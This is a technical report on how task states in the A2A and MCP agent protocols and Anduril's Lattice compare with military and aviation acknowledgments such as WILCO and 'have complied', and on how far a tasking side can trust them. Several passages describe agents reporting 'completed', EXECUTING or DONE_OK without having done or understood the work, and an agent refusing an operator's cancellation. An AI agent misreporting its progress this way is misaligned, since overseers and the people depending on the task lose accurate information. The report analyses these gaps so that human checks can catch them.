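# Task states in agent-to-agent and tool-calling protocols, and what they acknowledge to a military user

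## What are task states, and what does an acknowledgment have to show?

A task state is a short label, such as submitted, working or completed, that a program puts on work it has taken on so that whoever assigned the work can follow its progress. Two open protocols for AI systems, Agent2Agent (A2A) and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), define sets of these labels. A military user who connects AI agents through either protocol will see one of these labels where human staff would have replied to an order.

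Suppose a planning agent at a supply headquarters needs a truck to carry twenty pallets of drinking water to a field site by 0600. It sends the request to a second agent, run by a transport contractor, which immediately returns a task identifier and the state "submitted". The planning agent checks every few minutes and sees "working". At 2140 it sees "completed", along with a short document that gives a booking reference, a vehicle type and a pickup time. The planning agent marks the water as arranged and moves to the next item on its list.

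The contractor's agent has reported that a booking went through, and the planning agent has accepted the report without checking it, though nobody in this exchange has seen a truck.

### Agents, tool calls and the two protocols

A language model on its own produces text. A language-model agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop. The model reads the goal and the record of what has happened so far and picks a next step, then the surrounding software carries out that step and feeds the result back. Many of the steps are tool calls, in which the model writes the name of a function and the values to pass to it, and ordinary software runs the function and returns its output. For example, the model might call get_weather with the city New York. Other functions might look up a stock level, send a message or turn a camera.

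MCP is an open protocol by which an AI application calls tools and reads data held by a server. A2A is an open protocol by which one agent delegates work to another and follows its progress. Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. Version 1.0 froze in March 2026, and in August the project joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation. Ghumare (2026) notes in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, that the two often work together, because an agent that takes work over A2A will call MCP servers to do it. The contractor's agent could well accept the truck request over A2A and make the booking through an MCP tool. The A2A state that the planning agent reads would then depend on the state of the MCP call, which the planning agent never sees.

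The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists "opaque execution" among its guiding principles, which means that agents cooperate without showing each other their plans, memory or tools. This suits companies that want to do business without exposing their systems, but it leaves the agent that assigns a task with little information about the work beyond the states and outputs it receives.

Both protocols call the two parties client and server. Those words are easy to mix up when one program plays both parts, so this report uses "tasking side" for the person or program that gives the work and "performing side" for the agent or tool server that takes it and reports its state. The contractor's agent is the performing side when it takes work from the headquarters and the tasking side when it gives work to its own booking tool.

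### Why long work needs a recorded state

In an ordinary MCP tool call, the tasking side sends a request and waits for the answer. Vaswani (2026), in *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*, illustrates the problem with a tool that prepares a report. The tool has to search for data, clean it, analyze it, draw conclusions and format the result, and the caller can do nothing but wait. A2A has the same problem by default. According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the protocol's version 1 definitions, the call that sends a message waits until any task it starts has ended or needs something from the tasking side. The planning agent received the task's identifier at once only because it had set a field named return_immediately. Ghumare considers the default sensible for a five-second answer but bad for a twenty-minute research job, where it is a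 likely cause of timeouts.

When a waiting call times out, the tasking side cannot tell whether the work never began, is still running, or finished but the answer was lost. Asking again is risky because the headquarters could end up with two trucks. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984), a paper on where to put safeguards in a network, explains that what looks like a crash at the far end may be only a late acknowledgment, in which case the repeated request is a duplicate.

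A quick reply of "accepted" gives the tasking side little information. HTTP has had such a reply, status code 202, for decades. An older text of the HTTP standard, which Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia reproduces in *10.2.3 202 Accepted*, warns that the server may or may not eventually act on the request, and that HTTP has no way to send a second status code later. The tasking side learns that the work is in a queue and then hears nothing more.

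A task fills that gap. It is a unit of work with its own identifier and a recorded state, which the tasking side can look up as often as it likes. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the MCP extension for long-running work, describes tasks as durable state machines, meaning records that survive a dropped connection and move among a fixed set of states. The performing side may not hand over an identifier until the tasking side could successfully look it up, and the tasking side should save the identifier so that it can resume checking if it crashes. Under A2A, the tasking side can also keep a connection open for updates or register a web address where the performing side posts them.

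A terminal state is one that a task cannot leave, such as completed, failed or canceled. A task in an interrupted state is waiting for input or credentials from the tasking side. An artifact is an output, such as a document or data, attached to an A2A task as its result. The booking document was an artifact.

These mechanisms let two programs keep a shared record of a job over hours or days, even when a program restarts or messages are lost. But the program doing the job writes that record, and any mistaken entries are preserved along with the correct ones.

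### Five claims that an acknowledgment can make

An acknowledgment is any reply that tells the sender what has happened to an order. The word covers at least five separate claims, which are called levels of acknowledgment here. Some of these claims can be true while others are false. For example, suppose an office manager emails a caterer, "Lunch for forty, second-floor meeting room, noon next Tuesday."

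| Level | What it claims | How it can hold while the next level fails |
|---|---|---|
| Received | The order reached the performing side | The email is in the caterer's inbox, but the caterer takes "next Tuesday" to mean tomorrow |
| Understood | The performing side knows what the sender meant | The caterer has the right day, room and number, but has a wedding that day and declines |
| Accepted | The performing side undertakes to do it | The caterer agrees, and on Tuesday morning the van breaks down |
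| Carried out | The performing side did what the order asked | Forty lunches stand in the right room at noon, but the meeting has moved to another building |
| Had its intended effect | The sender's purpose came about | (Forty people have eaten) |

Engineers have run into most of these gaps. *RFC 8098* (Hansen and Melnikov, 2017), the internet standard for email read receipts, defines the receipt "displayed" to mean that a mail program showed the message to someone reading the mailbox. It adds that this does not guarantee that anyone read or understood the message. The 202 code means that a request was accepted, with no promise that it will be carried out. On the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, the network returned a small packet to the sender each time it delivered a message. Saltzer and colleagues reported that this packet was never very helpful to application programs, because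 it didn't show whether the receiving computer had acted on the message, and a good deal could go wrong between delivery and action. The sending application needed an acknowledgment of whether the action had been done, which only the application at the far end could send.

The levels do not always occur in order, so evidence for one is weak evidence for its neighbors. A caterer who has misread the date can accept an order in good faith and deliver forty lunches a week early. Every reply along the way will look normal, because the sender sees the same acceptance whether or not the caterer read the order correctly. Radio operators guard against this by having the receiver repeat the order back, and they have fixed replies such as WILCO ("will comply") for acceptance. The intended effect can also occur without performance. If the caterer never turns up and somebody orders pizza, the forty people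 still eat.

Acceptance differs in kind from the other four. "Received" and "carried out" describe something that has already happened, and they are true or false when the performing side sends them. By sending "accepted", the performing side makes a commitment that it can then keep or break. To test an acceptance, the tasking side has to ask whether the performing side is able and bound to follow through, and a record of past events can't fully settle that.

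### Self-report and checkable acknowledgment

A self-report is a claim about a task that rests only on the word of the side that performed it. A checkable acknowledgment is a report that the tasking side can test against evidence the reporting agent does not control. A self-report may well be true, but it comes without such evidence.

The acknowledgment that Saltzer and colleagues most wanted was "I did it." It has to come from the party that did the work, so unless something is added to it, even this most useful reply is a self-report. For copying a file between two computers, they proposed comparing checksums, which are short numbers that change if the data changes. The receiving computer reads the finished copy back from its disk, calculates the checksum and returns it to the sender, which counts the copy as successful only if the checksum matches that of the original.

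They also recount what happened at M.I.T. when programmers relied on a weaker assurance. The network checked each packet as it crossed each link, and the programmers took this to mean that files arrived intact. The link checks were accurate, but they didn't cover data while a gateway computer held it between links. One gateway was swapping a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it handled. This corrupted part of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare their files by hand with old printed listings.

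The checksum comparison works well against accidents, which it was meant to catch. It is weaker against a performing side that reports carelessly or falsely, because the receiving computer does the final calculation itself and could work out the right number from the incoming data without ever saving the file. Hansen and Melnikov warn that people forge read receipts as easily as they forge email. A verified signature would stop that forgery, but it would not prove that the real recipient's report is true.

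How much an A2A artifact shows depends on the task. If the task was to translate a manual, the artifact is the translation, and the tasking side can have someone read it. An artifact for getting a truck to a depot is a document about the truck, written by the contractor's agent. The booking reference becomes evidence once the planning agent looks it up in the trucking company's system. A depot gate log is better evidence, and a pallet count by the unit at the field site is better still, because each is a more direct check on whether the water arrived.

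### Three questions to put to any state

The same three questions sort out what a given state is worth:

1. Who sets it?
2. What do the rules oblige that party to have done first?
3. What evidence comes with it?

The contractor's agent set the completed state that the planning agent read at 2140. Google Cloud's reference defines that state as a task that has finished successfully but sets no test of success, so the agent performing the task decides whether it succeeded. The same reference requires a task to have an identifier and a status but not artifacts, so the contractor's agent did not have to supply the booking reference that the headquarters received. The sample completion notice that Ghumare prints contains only two identifiers and the state. MCP requires a result with the completed state, although a tool call that returns an error report also counts as completed.

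MCP's rules require a server to store a new task before it returns the task's identifier. The tasking side can check this within a second by looking the task up. A successful lookup shows that the record exists, but not whether anyone has started work on it.

### Why a military integrator cares

Integrators, who connect agents to command, logistics or sensor systems, face the problem that other units act on a status report before anyone inspects the result. A2A allows this. According to the A2A Project's *Life of a Task*, a page of the protocol's 2025 documentation, the side assigning the work can create dependent tasks as soon as the task they rely on is complete. In its example, one task books a flight to Helsinki, and when that finishes, others book a hotel and a snowmobile trip. If the flight booking was wrong, the traveler loses some deposits.

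At the supply headquarters, people and programs that see the truck's task marked "completed" might release the standby vehicle to another unit, assign an escort to the 0600 run and take the field site off the list of shortages. That one word is all they see. If no truck comes, the people waiting for water at 0600 will be the first to find out, after the standby vehicle has gone to the other unit. Correcting the record also takes longer than creating it. A task in a terminal state cannot restart, so a correction needs a new task, and someone has to find everyone who acted on the old one. A2A Project counts the restart rule as an advantage because others can refer to a finished task knowing that it will not change.

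Some of these actions make sense only together, such as sending a truck and its escort. For such cases, Saltzer and colleagues called for a two-phase commit, in which a coordinator tells all parties to proceed only after each has confirmed that it is ready. A "completed" status from one agent does not show that the others are ready.

People reading the same label also need different levels of acknowledgment from it. The escort commander can make plans using a firm acceptance with a pickup time. The clerk who keeps the list of shortages needs to know that the water has arrived, which a completed booking does not show.

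## What do military and aviation systems acknowledge?

Military and aviation message systems give the sender of an order several replies, whereas everyone at the supply headquarters had only the word "completed". One reply means that a computer has stored the order, and another means that a crew has agreed to carry it out. Some systems have a further reply for when the crew has finished. The designers expected trained people at both ends, so these replies are a useful standard for judging states that software sets on its own.

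### Five replies to a military order

A tactical data link carries short, formatted messages between military computers, usually by radio. Northrop Grumman's *Understanding Voice and Data Link Networking* (2014), a guidebook for operators, describes Link 16 and Variable Message Format (VMF). Link 16, which US and NATO forces use, is a jam-resistant link that divides 128 time slots a second among the units on the network. VMF is a message standard that can be sent by different means of transmission.

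The US Department of Defense's *Connectionless Data Transfer Application Layer Standard* (2021) defines the header on a VMF message. "Connectionless" means that the sender transmits without first opening a connection to the receiver, so a successful transmission doesn't show that anyone received the message. The sender needs a reply to confirm receipt, and that reply should be short because, according to the standard's 2005 edition, these messages travel over channels with limited bandwidth.

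Military users distinguish five replies to an order:

| Reply | Who or what normally generates it | What it claims |
|---|---|---|
| Machine receipt | The receiving computer, automatically | The message arrived |
| Operator acknowledgment | A person at the receiving end | Someone has seen the message |
| WILCO | A person who can commit the unit | The unit has understood the order and will carry it out |
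| Have complied | The unit that had the order | The unit has carried out the order |
| Cannot comply | The unit that had the order | The unit will not be carrying out the order |

A machine receipt shows that the equipment at the far end is working and has the message. It arrives just as promptly if the operator has left the vehicle. Military high-frequency radios that set up their own links have a command for requesting an operator acknowledgment. A radio that receives this command must prompt its operator to acknowledge by hand. It sends a positive reply only if the operator does so, and a negative one if the operator refuses or does nothing before a time limit.

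WILCO combines the second and third levels of acknowledgment, understanding and acceptance, and the sender has only the receiver's word for both.

The sender can act on "cannot comply" immediately. If the contractor's agent had refused the truck request at 2140, the headquarters would have had more than eight hours to find another vehicle. A false refusal wastes one available truck, but a false "have complied" is more harmful because it stops people from looking for a replacement.

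The corresponding replies in Link 16 are harder to study from public sources. *Ersatz MIL-STD-6016* (2026), which reconstructs the link's messages from such sources, lists a J1.3 Acknowledgment message whose stated purpose is to acknowledge received messages. It gives only a name and a short description for J1.3, as it does for 71 of the 78 message types it lists, and refers readers to the official standard for the fields. An integrator who wants an agent to read or send Link 16 acknowledgments will need that standard.

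### Testing a report of compliance

"Have complied" is a self-report, like "completed", because it comes from the unit that did the work. A military commander often has other information to check it against.

Suppose a controller orders a patrol aircraft to a new station, and the crew later reports that it has arrived. *Ersatz MIL-STD-6016* describes two messages that provide different grades of evidence for that report. In J2.2, the aircraft sends its own position, altitude and course roughly every 12 seconds. J3.2 gives the position, speed and course of an aircraft that a surveillance unit is tracking. The reconstruction gives both entries only a medium confidence rating.

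The J2.2 position comes from the aircraft's own equipment, which makes it more dependable than a spoken radio report, but a faulty navigation system would mislead both the crew and the controller. A J3.2 track from another unit's radar would expose the fault, because the aircraft doesn't control that radar. Northrop Grumman lists self-reporting as a source of data-link information alongside radar, sonar and visual observation. A commander who knows which source produced a position can judge how far to rely on it.

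Armed forces use battle damage assessment to estimate what an attack achieved, because a track can't show this. Analysts base the estimate on imagery and other reports. A crew that reports "have complied" after attacking a bridge has released its weapons and may have seen an explosion through smoke. A drone image the next morning may show a hole in the deck. Someone may still have to watch the road for a day to find out whether trucks can cross.

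The assessment can also be late or wrong. Cloud may hide the bridge, and a hole that seems from above to close the bridge may leave one lane open. Its advantage over the crew's report is that analysts can use evidence the crew did not produce. The pallet count at the field site would provide the same kind of independent check on the water delivery, with much less effort.

### How pilots answer a written clearance

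Controllers and pilots can exchange written messages through controller-pilot data link communications (CPDLC). An aviation safety article, *Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)*, describes the system as a supplement to voice, used only for messages that are not time-critical. Whether a message is time-critical depends on the traffic and on how fast the equipment and the people respond.

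When a controller sends a crew a clearance to climb from 33,000 to 35,000 feet, the aircraft's computer may first return a logical acknowledgment. The computer generates it automatically, without the pilot, to show that the message has arrived in usable form. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *ENR 7.2 Data Link Procedures* for oceanic airspace lists this acknowledgment in its table of replies with the words "only if required".

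The crew then reads the clearance and replies WILCO to accept it, UNABLE to refuse it or STANDBY to tell the controller that an answer will follow. L3Harris' *NAS Data Communications Guide* (2026) has a separate section on when to use each reply. It treats loading a route clearance into the flight management system (the computer that guides the aircraft along its route) as a further step. A crew can therefore accept a new route correctly and still make a mistake when loading it.

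Under the oceanic procedures, WILCO and UNABLE both close the controller's message. STANDBY and the logical acknowledgment are not on the list of closing replies, so after either of them the controller is still waiting for an answer. After a STANDBY, the side performing the task, here the crew, has to send the next message, unlike in an interrupted state in A2A or MCP.

Two of the other closing replies concern a problem with the exchange itself. ERROR means that something has gone wrong with the message. NOT CURRENT DATA AUTHORITY means that the sender is not the ground facility currently authorized to instruct the aircraft by data link. This reply helps protect the crew from correctly formatted instructions sent by the wrong facility.

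A WILCO closes the message before the aircraft begins to climb. The FAA table has no reply meaning "have complied" for this kind of clearance, so the controller has to learn about the climb in some other way. Ground radar measures the aircraft's position independently, but the altitude on the controller's screen usually comes from the aircraft's own altimeter, which the aircraft reports by radio.

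CPDLC separates acceptance from performance more firmly than an A2A task does. The CPDLC exchange ends when the crew makes a commitment, and the controller then watches whether the crew keeps it. An A2A task ends when the performing side reports that the work is over, which makes it easier for the tasking side to stop watching then.

The rules also limit which instructions controllers can send through the system. FAA's *Section 2. En Route Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)* bars controllers from using it to clear an aircraft out of a holding pattern or to change the speed of an aircraft on a route with published speed restrictions. These limits apply even though a pilot could answer either instruction with WILCO.

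### When the answer is late or missing

A controller who gets no reply can't tell whether the crew has begun to climb, and is in much the same position as the planning agent whose call has timed out.

If a controller is uncertain whether a clearance reached the aircraft, the FAA requires the controller to keep protecting the airspace that goes with it until the crew sends an appropriate operational response. In the example, the controller must keep other traffic clear of the climb to 35,000 feet, even though the aircraft may still be at 33,000. If the expected response doesn't come, the controller must make sure that the crew received the clearance.

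The rule requires an operational response, so an automatic logical acknowledgment does not satisfy it. It places the burden of uncertainty on the controller, who can best bear it because controllers can usually route other traffic around an empty block of air for a few minutes. The supply headquarters could follow the same rule by holding the standby vehicle until someone at the depot confirms that the truck has left.

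Timers keep a sender from waiting indefinitely. CPDLC equipment starts one for each message that needs a reply, and European systems time the logical acknowledgment separately. A missing logical acknowledgment suggests a delivery problem, while a logical acknowledgment with no WILCO suggests that the crew is busy or has not noticed the message. The controller may want to call by voice in either case, but the two timers help the controller see where the exchange stopped.

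A reply that seems to come directly from a pilot can be partly automated. Inventors have proposed equipment that delays a STANDBY after the pilot selects it and sends it just before the timer runs out, giving the pilot as much time as possible to answer. With such equipment, the STANDBY's arrival would not show when the pilot had read the message.

A message can also arrive too late to be safe. If the climb clearance spent ten minutes in a queue, the controller might by then have given the same altitude to another flight. Some aircraft have a message latency monitor, which alerts the crew or rejects the message if it is older than a set maximum. Air traffic services over the North Atlantic send that maximum to every connected aircraft as it enters each control area, according to OPSGROUP's *New CPDLC procedure on the NAT*.

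Controllers send the maximum-latency setting to all aircraft because they can't tailor the message to each type, although some aircraft have no latency monitor. OPSGROUP advises crews to find out in advance how their own equipment will handle the setting. Sending it does not establish that a given aircraft will enforce it. An integrator who attaches an expiry time to an agent's order would also need to check whether the receiving system will enforce it.

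### Readback and the duty to listen

When a controller gives a new altitude by voice, the pilot repeats it with the aircraft's call sign. The controller must listen to this readback and correct any errors. A plain "roger" would show only that the pilot had heard the transmission.

Readback lets the sender check the pilot's understanding by comparing the reply with the intended order, whereas with WILCO the sender has to trust that the pilot understood. If the pilot hears "three seven zero" instead of "three five zero", the pilot reads back the wrong number while there is still time to correct it.

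Readback works only if the pilot repeats the instruction and the controller checks the repetition. A busy controller who expects to hear "three five zero" may miss a wrong number, and the pilot will take the lack of a correction as agreement. If another crew with a similar call sign answers, the controller may hear the correct altitude from the wrong aircraft. A pilot can also read back the correct altitude and then enter a different one on the instrument panel, which readback can't catch because the exchange is already over.

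A CPDLC WILCO doesn't repeat the altitude, so a crew that misreads the clearance sends the same reply as one that reads it correctly, and the controller has less chance to notice the mistake. However, the crew can reread the written clearance, and *Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)* lists a lower chance of miscommunication, including confusion over call signs, among the system's benefits.

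An integrator can also ask an AI agent for a readback, but a word-for-word copy of the order shows only that the agent received it.

### Lattice puts the same words in an agent's hands

Anduril, a US defense company, publishes documentation for developers who connect equipment and software to its Lattice system. The *Tasks overview* defines a taskable agent as a service, asset, group or human that can accept and perform tasks, and a task's status as the stage of its lifecycle "as reported by the agent". The statuses borrow heavily from military messaging, and each roughly matches one of the replies already described.

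| Lattice status | Who normally sets it | Closest military reply | Closest CPDLC reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| SENT | Lattice | None | None |
| MACHINE_RECEIPT | The agent | Machine receipt | Logical acknowledgment |
| ACK | The agent | Operator acknowledgment | STANDBY, loosely |
| WILCO | The agent | WILCO | WILCO |
| EXECUTING | The agent | None | None |
| DONE_OK | The agent | Have complied | None |
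| DONE_NOT_OK | The agent | Cannot comply, or a report of failure | UNABLE, if the agent refuses at the start |

Lattice itself sets only the SENT status. The agent carrying out the task normally reports every later status itself, including the two terminal states, DONE_OK and DONE_NOT_OK. Operators can also update a status, and the task's record identifies who made the last update.

Anduril's *Lifecycle*, an older documentation page, explains that MACHINE_RECEIPT means the agent has received a task but not acknowledged it, and ACK means the agent has acknowledged it. The difference matters when the agent is a person with a tablet, because the tablet can send the first status and the person the second. But a single program may send both a millisecond apart, and the operator then learns nothing more from ACK than from MACHINE_RECEIPT, unless the developer has made the program check something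 in between.

Anduril also calls the lifecycle "intentionally flexible", and its example allows an agent to report either MACHINE_RECEIPT or ACK on receiving a task. The sample program in Anduril's developer guide, *Integrate an agent*, skips MACHINE_RECEIPT, ACK and WILCO and reports EXECUTING as soon as a task arrives.

That sample also shows that an agent can report EXECUTING without understanding its task. The program reads the task's type and target before it reports EXECUTING. If it doesn't recognize the type or finds no target, it writes a note in its own log and reports EXECUTING anyway. Anduril presents the code as a demonstration and tells developers to check that the agent can perform a task before starting it. If a developer copied the sample without adding that check, the agent would report that it was executing tasks it could not interpret.

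An operator could use the status version, a number that rises with each update, to notice the missing steps. In the guide's full sequence, EXECUTING is version 5, while the sample reaches it at version 2. However, the agent supplies this number, and a program can send all the intermediate statuses without doing anything between them.

Lattice does not wait for an agent to acknowledge a task sent over a stream, so if the connection drops unnoticed, the agent may miss the task without anyone knowing. Anduril recommends heartbeats, small regular messages that let the agent detect a dead connection and reconnect. On one type of stream, they arrive every 30 seconds by default, but on the other, the developer has to request them. The heartbeats go to the agent, so an operator who sees a task remain at SENT still has to find out why.

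An agent reports the same terminal state, DONE_NOT_OK, whether it rejects a task or tries it and fails. The two cases have different error codes, and Anduril recommends including a descriptive error with this status. The distinction matters because the equipment is probably where it was after a refusal but might be stranded halfway to the target after a failure.

DONE_OK can also be ambiguous. An agent may report it because it has determined that the objective is met, or because an operator has asked it to complete the task. One sample program responds to a request to complete by going directly to DONE_OK, without testing whether the objective was met. Someone reading the record later could mistake an operator's decision to end a search for proof that the search succeeded.

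An order to stop needs its own acknowledgment. Anduril's older page says the agent stops immediately when it receives a cancellation request and then reports DONE_NOT_OK. Under the newer guide, the agent can refuse, in which case it keeps its current status and attaches a rejection error. An operator who looks only at the status will therefore see EXECUTING both before and after the request. Refusal may be safer when a drone is close to landing, but the operator needs to know about it at once if the unit has just learned that friendly troops are in the search area.

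Lattice can hold evidence beyond the task status. Assets publish their position and health, and each report has a field for its source. An operator can compare an agent's claim to be searching an area with the location of its drone. The value of the comparison depends on who published the location. In Anduril's sample, the same developer's program supplies a drone's position and a "healthy" reading from fixed values in the code. This is reasonable for a demonstration, but the result would look normal to someone who saw nothing else. A track from another unit's sensor would be a better check.

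These details matter when an integrator connects an outside agent to Lattice. If the contractor's agent returns the A2A state "submitted", the developer of the connecting software has to map it to a Lattice status. If the developer chooses WILCO, the duty officer will see a commitment to deliver the water that the contractor's agent may never have made.

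## What does each state in the Agent2Agent protocol commit an agent to?

Some A2A states roughly match a machine receipt and the military replies "have complied" and "cannot comply". None of the nine states matches WILCO, because none means that an agent has undertaken to do the work. The official definitions are only a line or two long, so what a state means in practice depends heavily on the code that sets it.

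### How A2A reached version 1.0

The Linux Foundation (2025) launched a project to host A2A on June 23, 2025, after Google had published the protocol that April. Ghumare lists AWS, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow as founding organizations. IBM's rival Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A that August. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), which announced the project's latest move on August 17, reports production use in supply chains and financial services. The foundation hosts the project, however, and so has an interest in promoting it.

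Version 1.0, which froze on March 12, 2026, was still current on September 1, when Ghumare published the second part of the guide. Many programs were slower to adopt it. The project's JavaScript library, for example, reached 1.0 only in July. Version 1.0 also spells the states differently from version 0.3, with "working" becoming "TASK_STATE_WORKING". A client has to name its version in every request, and a server treats a request without one as version 0.3. An integrator needs to know which version a contractor's agent uses before relying on the 1.0 definitions.

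### Nine states, all set by the performing side

Google Cloud's reference defines the nine states and marks which of them are terminal or interrupted. Ghumare calls "submitted" and "working" the active states.

| Group | State | Official definition | Closest military reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Submitted | "a task has been successfully submitted and acknowledged" | Machine receipt |
| Active | Working | "a task is actively being processed by the agent" | None |
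| Interrupted | Input required | "the agent requires additional user input to proceed" | None |
| Interrupted | Auth required | "authentication is required to proceed" | None |
| Terminal | Completed | "a task has finished successfully" | Have complied |
| Terminal | Failed | "a task has finished with an error" | Cannot comply, loosely |
| Terminal | Canceled | "a task was canceled before completion" | None |
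| Terminal | Rejected | "the agent has decided to not perform the task" | Cannot comply |
| Unspecified | Unspecified | "the task is in an unknown or indeterminate state" | None |

The performing side sets all of these states. The tasking side can send more input or ask for a cancellation, but unlike a Lattice operator, it cannot change the state itself.

A status must contain a state. It may also contain a message and the time the performing side recorded the status. Without the time, the planning agent at the supply headquarters can't tell whether a "working" state was recorded a minute ago or at noon.

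A2A has an "unspecified" state because its definitions use Protocol Buffers, a data format in which every list of values needs an entry for zero. A program that doesn't set a state may send that entry by accident. The state is neither terminal nor interrupted, so the tasking side doesn't know whether to wait, answer or give up, and it is safest to act as if no report had arrived.

### Submitted and working

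"Submitted" comes closest to a machine receipt. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires a server to authenticate each request and check its parameters before processing it. A "submitted" from a server that follows these rules shows that a correctly formatted request arrived and met the server's login requirements. The checks catch a request with missing parts but not a delivery address that doesn't exist, and the rules don't require the server to have interpreted the order.

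Ghumare points out that the project's software keeps task records in memory by default, so a server that restarts loses them unless its developer has connected a database. The planning agent could therefore see "submitted" at 1900 and get an error at 1930 that no such task exists, even though the contractor's dispatcher is already looking for a driver.

"Working" adds the claim that the agent is processing the task. Google Cloud's reference does not specify how often an agent must renew that claim, or how much progress it must have made. A lookup returns the latest recorded state, so if the agent's program hangs, the task can stay at "working" until someone investigates. The status message doesn't necessarily show progress either, because it can be fixed text in the code. In the sample server that Ghumare prints, the message accompanying "working" is always "Processing...".

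### Input required and auth required

An agent that needs more information moves the task to "input required". In the specification's example, a user asks an agent to book a flight, and the agent pauses the task to ask which cities the user wants to fly between. The user answers in a new message with the same task identifier.

The question is evidence of what the agent has understood, because the tasking side can compare it with the order. If the contractor's agent asks which gate the truck should use at the field site, it has probably understood that the job is a delivery to that site. If it asks how many passengers will be traveling, the planning agent has found a misunderstanding hours before 0600. This is the closest the A2A states come to a readback, but it happens only when the agent notices that something is missing. An agent that misreads the destination without realizing it will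 start work without asking. The message is also optional, so an agent can pause without saying what it needs.

"Auth required" means the agent needs credentials, and Ghumare extends it to cases where the agent needs a person's approval. The tasking side can supply what the agent needs, negotiate or refuse. If the tasking side is itself an agent working on a task for someone else, it can move its own task to "auth required" and pass the request up. For example, if the contractor's agent needs permission to enter a restricted depot, it pauses its task, the planning agent pauses the larger supply task, and a duty officer sees the request.

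Two of the rules Ghumare describes matter to that officer. An agent may not treat the state as permission for anything, so the contractor's agent has to wait for a credential. It also may not assume that a credential received during one pause covers later messages on the same task. Credentials should travel over a separate channel, because every agent in a chain could read a credential that passed through it. The state still doesn't show the tasking side whether the performing side obeys these rules. A depot that issues single-use gate passes would enforce the second rule regardless of what the contractor's agent did.

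### Four ways to end a task

The definition of "completed" sets no test of success, and it doesn't bind the tasking side to accept the result. The A2A Project calls the client "the real judge" of whether a result is acceptable. In its example, a user asks for a picture of a sailboat, receives one with the state "completed", and then asks for a red boat. The agent creates a second task with its own identifier and a new picture. The first task stays "completed" forever, because A2A has no state for the tasking side to record that it turned down a result. If the headquarters rejects the contractor's truck as too small, the contractor's server will still show a successful task.

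"Failed" means the task ended with an error. The definition doesn't require the performing side to explain the error or undo anything. For example, the contractor's agent might book a truck, crash while writing its report and end the task as "failed". If a planning agent then books another truck, it will have two.

"Canceled" doesn't show who canceled the task or how far the work had gone. The status would be the same for a truck that turned back at the depot gate and one that never left the garage.

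A task is "rejected" when the agent has decided not to perform it. A2A separates this from "failed", whereas Lattice uses DONE_NOT_OK for both and leaves the distinction to error codes. According to Google Cloud's reference, an agent can reject a task while creating it or later, when it finds that it can't or won't go on, so a rejection may come after some of the work has been done. If the contractor's agent rejects the truck request within a second, it has probably done nothing, but if it does so after two hours of "working", the headquarters should ask whether it has booked anything.

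### Acceptance has no state of its own

According to the A2A Project's 2025 page, acceptance can happen outside the task states. An agent can use plain messages to negotiate whether it will accept a task, and it can reply with a task once it has matched the request to something it can do. On this account, an agent that creates a task has understood the request and taken it on.

The tasking side can't depend on that, because an agent may still reject a task after creating it. A task can therefore exist before the agent has decided whether to accept it. The sample server described below, for example, creates the task from the incoming message before it passes the message to the agent.

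An explicit acceptance would therefore have to be a sentence in a message, such as "We will have a truck at the depot by 0300." The specification protects messages less than states. The performing side decides which messages to keep in a task's history, and messages from before the task was created may be missing from it. If the tasking side loses its connection, it may also miss some of the messages that accompany status changes. The specification forbids both sides from relying on messages to deliver critical information. An integrator who wants something like a WILCO from an A2A agent would have to define its wording and save a copy on the tasking side.

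A server may also answer a request with a plain message instead of creating a task. According to A2A Project, this ends the interaction. The project describes a simple kind of agent that always replies this way, probably because it is little more than a language model with a few tools. If the contractor's agent answers, "Sure, I'll arrange a truck for 0600," a human reader would take this as a promise, but the headquarters would have no task identifier to look up and no state to follow. It would be wise to treat the order as unaccepted until a task exists.

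### The first reply may also be the last

By default, the call that sends a request waits and returns one answer at the end. The tasking side therefore never sees "submitted" or "working" in the reply to that call, and it gets no separate receipt beforehand. A controller using CPDLC can tell from a missing reply where the exchange stopped, but the planning agent could not.

The default is most awkward when the connection fails, because the performing side generates the task's identifier and sends it in the reply. If a twenty-minute call drops after nineteen minutes, the planning agent has no identifier to look up the task with.

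A copy of the specification on a personal GitHub site is inconsistent about whether the call waits. It makes waiting the default, but its description of the same operation requires the call to return immediately. One of its examples follows the second rule, with the server replying "submitted" at once when a user asks for a sales report without setting the return_immediately field.

The waiting rule is better supported. The specification makes its Protocol Buffers file the authoritative definition of every request, and Google Cloud's reference for the version 1 package documents the return_immediately field and includes the wait. Corti's *Send a message*, a guide from a company that runs A2A agents, also says that its server waits unless the caller sets the field, in which case the reply comes back as "submitted". But a developer who followed the other passage could build a server that always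 returns at once, and a planning agent that expected to wait might then read "submitted" as the final answer. Integrators should set the field explicitly and test what each server does.

Streaming, which keeps a connection open for updates, avoids much of the problem. When streaming, a server that creates a task must send the task first, so the planning agent gets an early receipt and an identifier.

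### Which state may follow which?

Version 1.0 of the protocol specifies how a task ends but leaves most of the earlier transitions between states undefined. A server must answer any message to a task in a terminal state with an UnsupportedOperationError. Google Cloud's reference doesn't include a table of which states may follow which.

Developers have filled the gap themselves. a2akit's *Task Lifecycle*, the documentation for a third-party toolkit, includes its own diagram. In a2akit, a task becomes "submitted" when the request arrives and "working" when a worker process picks it up. A task waiting for input returns to "submitted" when the input arrives, and waits for a worker again. Another toolkit could send it straight back to "working". A planning agent that sees "submitted" a second time can't assume that something has gone wrong.

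A2A's rules also allow a task to skip states. In one of the specification's examples, a user asks about the weather and the first reply is "completed". In the sales report example, the task is "submitted" at 11:00 and the completion notice comes at 18:30, with no update in between. Some military operators would take a missing step as a warning, because a unit that reports "have complied" without having sent a WILCO has skipped part of the procedure.

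The project's software checks the order of some events. Ghumare reports that a version 1.0 server raises an error if its code sends a status update before the task, or a plain message after the task. These checks, like the project's conformance tools, concern the form of the exchange, so a server can pass them all and still report "completed" for a truck booking that no one has made.

### Repeated requests and repeated notices

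Each A2A message carries an identifier that its sender creates. A server may use it to recognize a request that the planning agent repeats after a timeout, but the specification doesn't require this. A server that ignores the identifier could book two trucks for one request and still comply with the specification.

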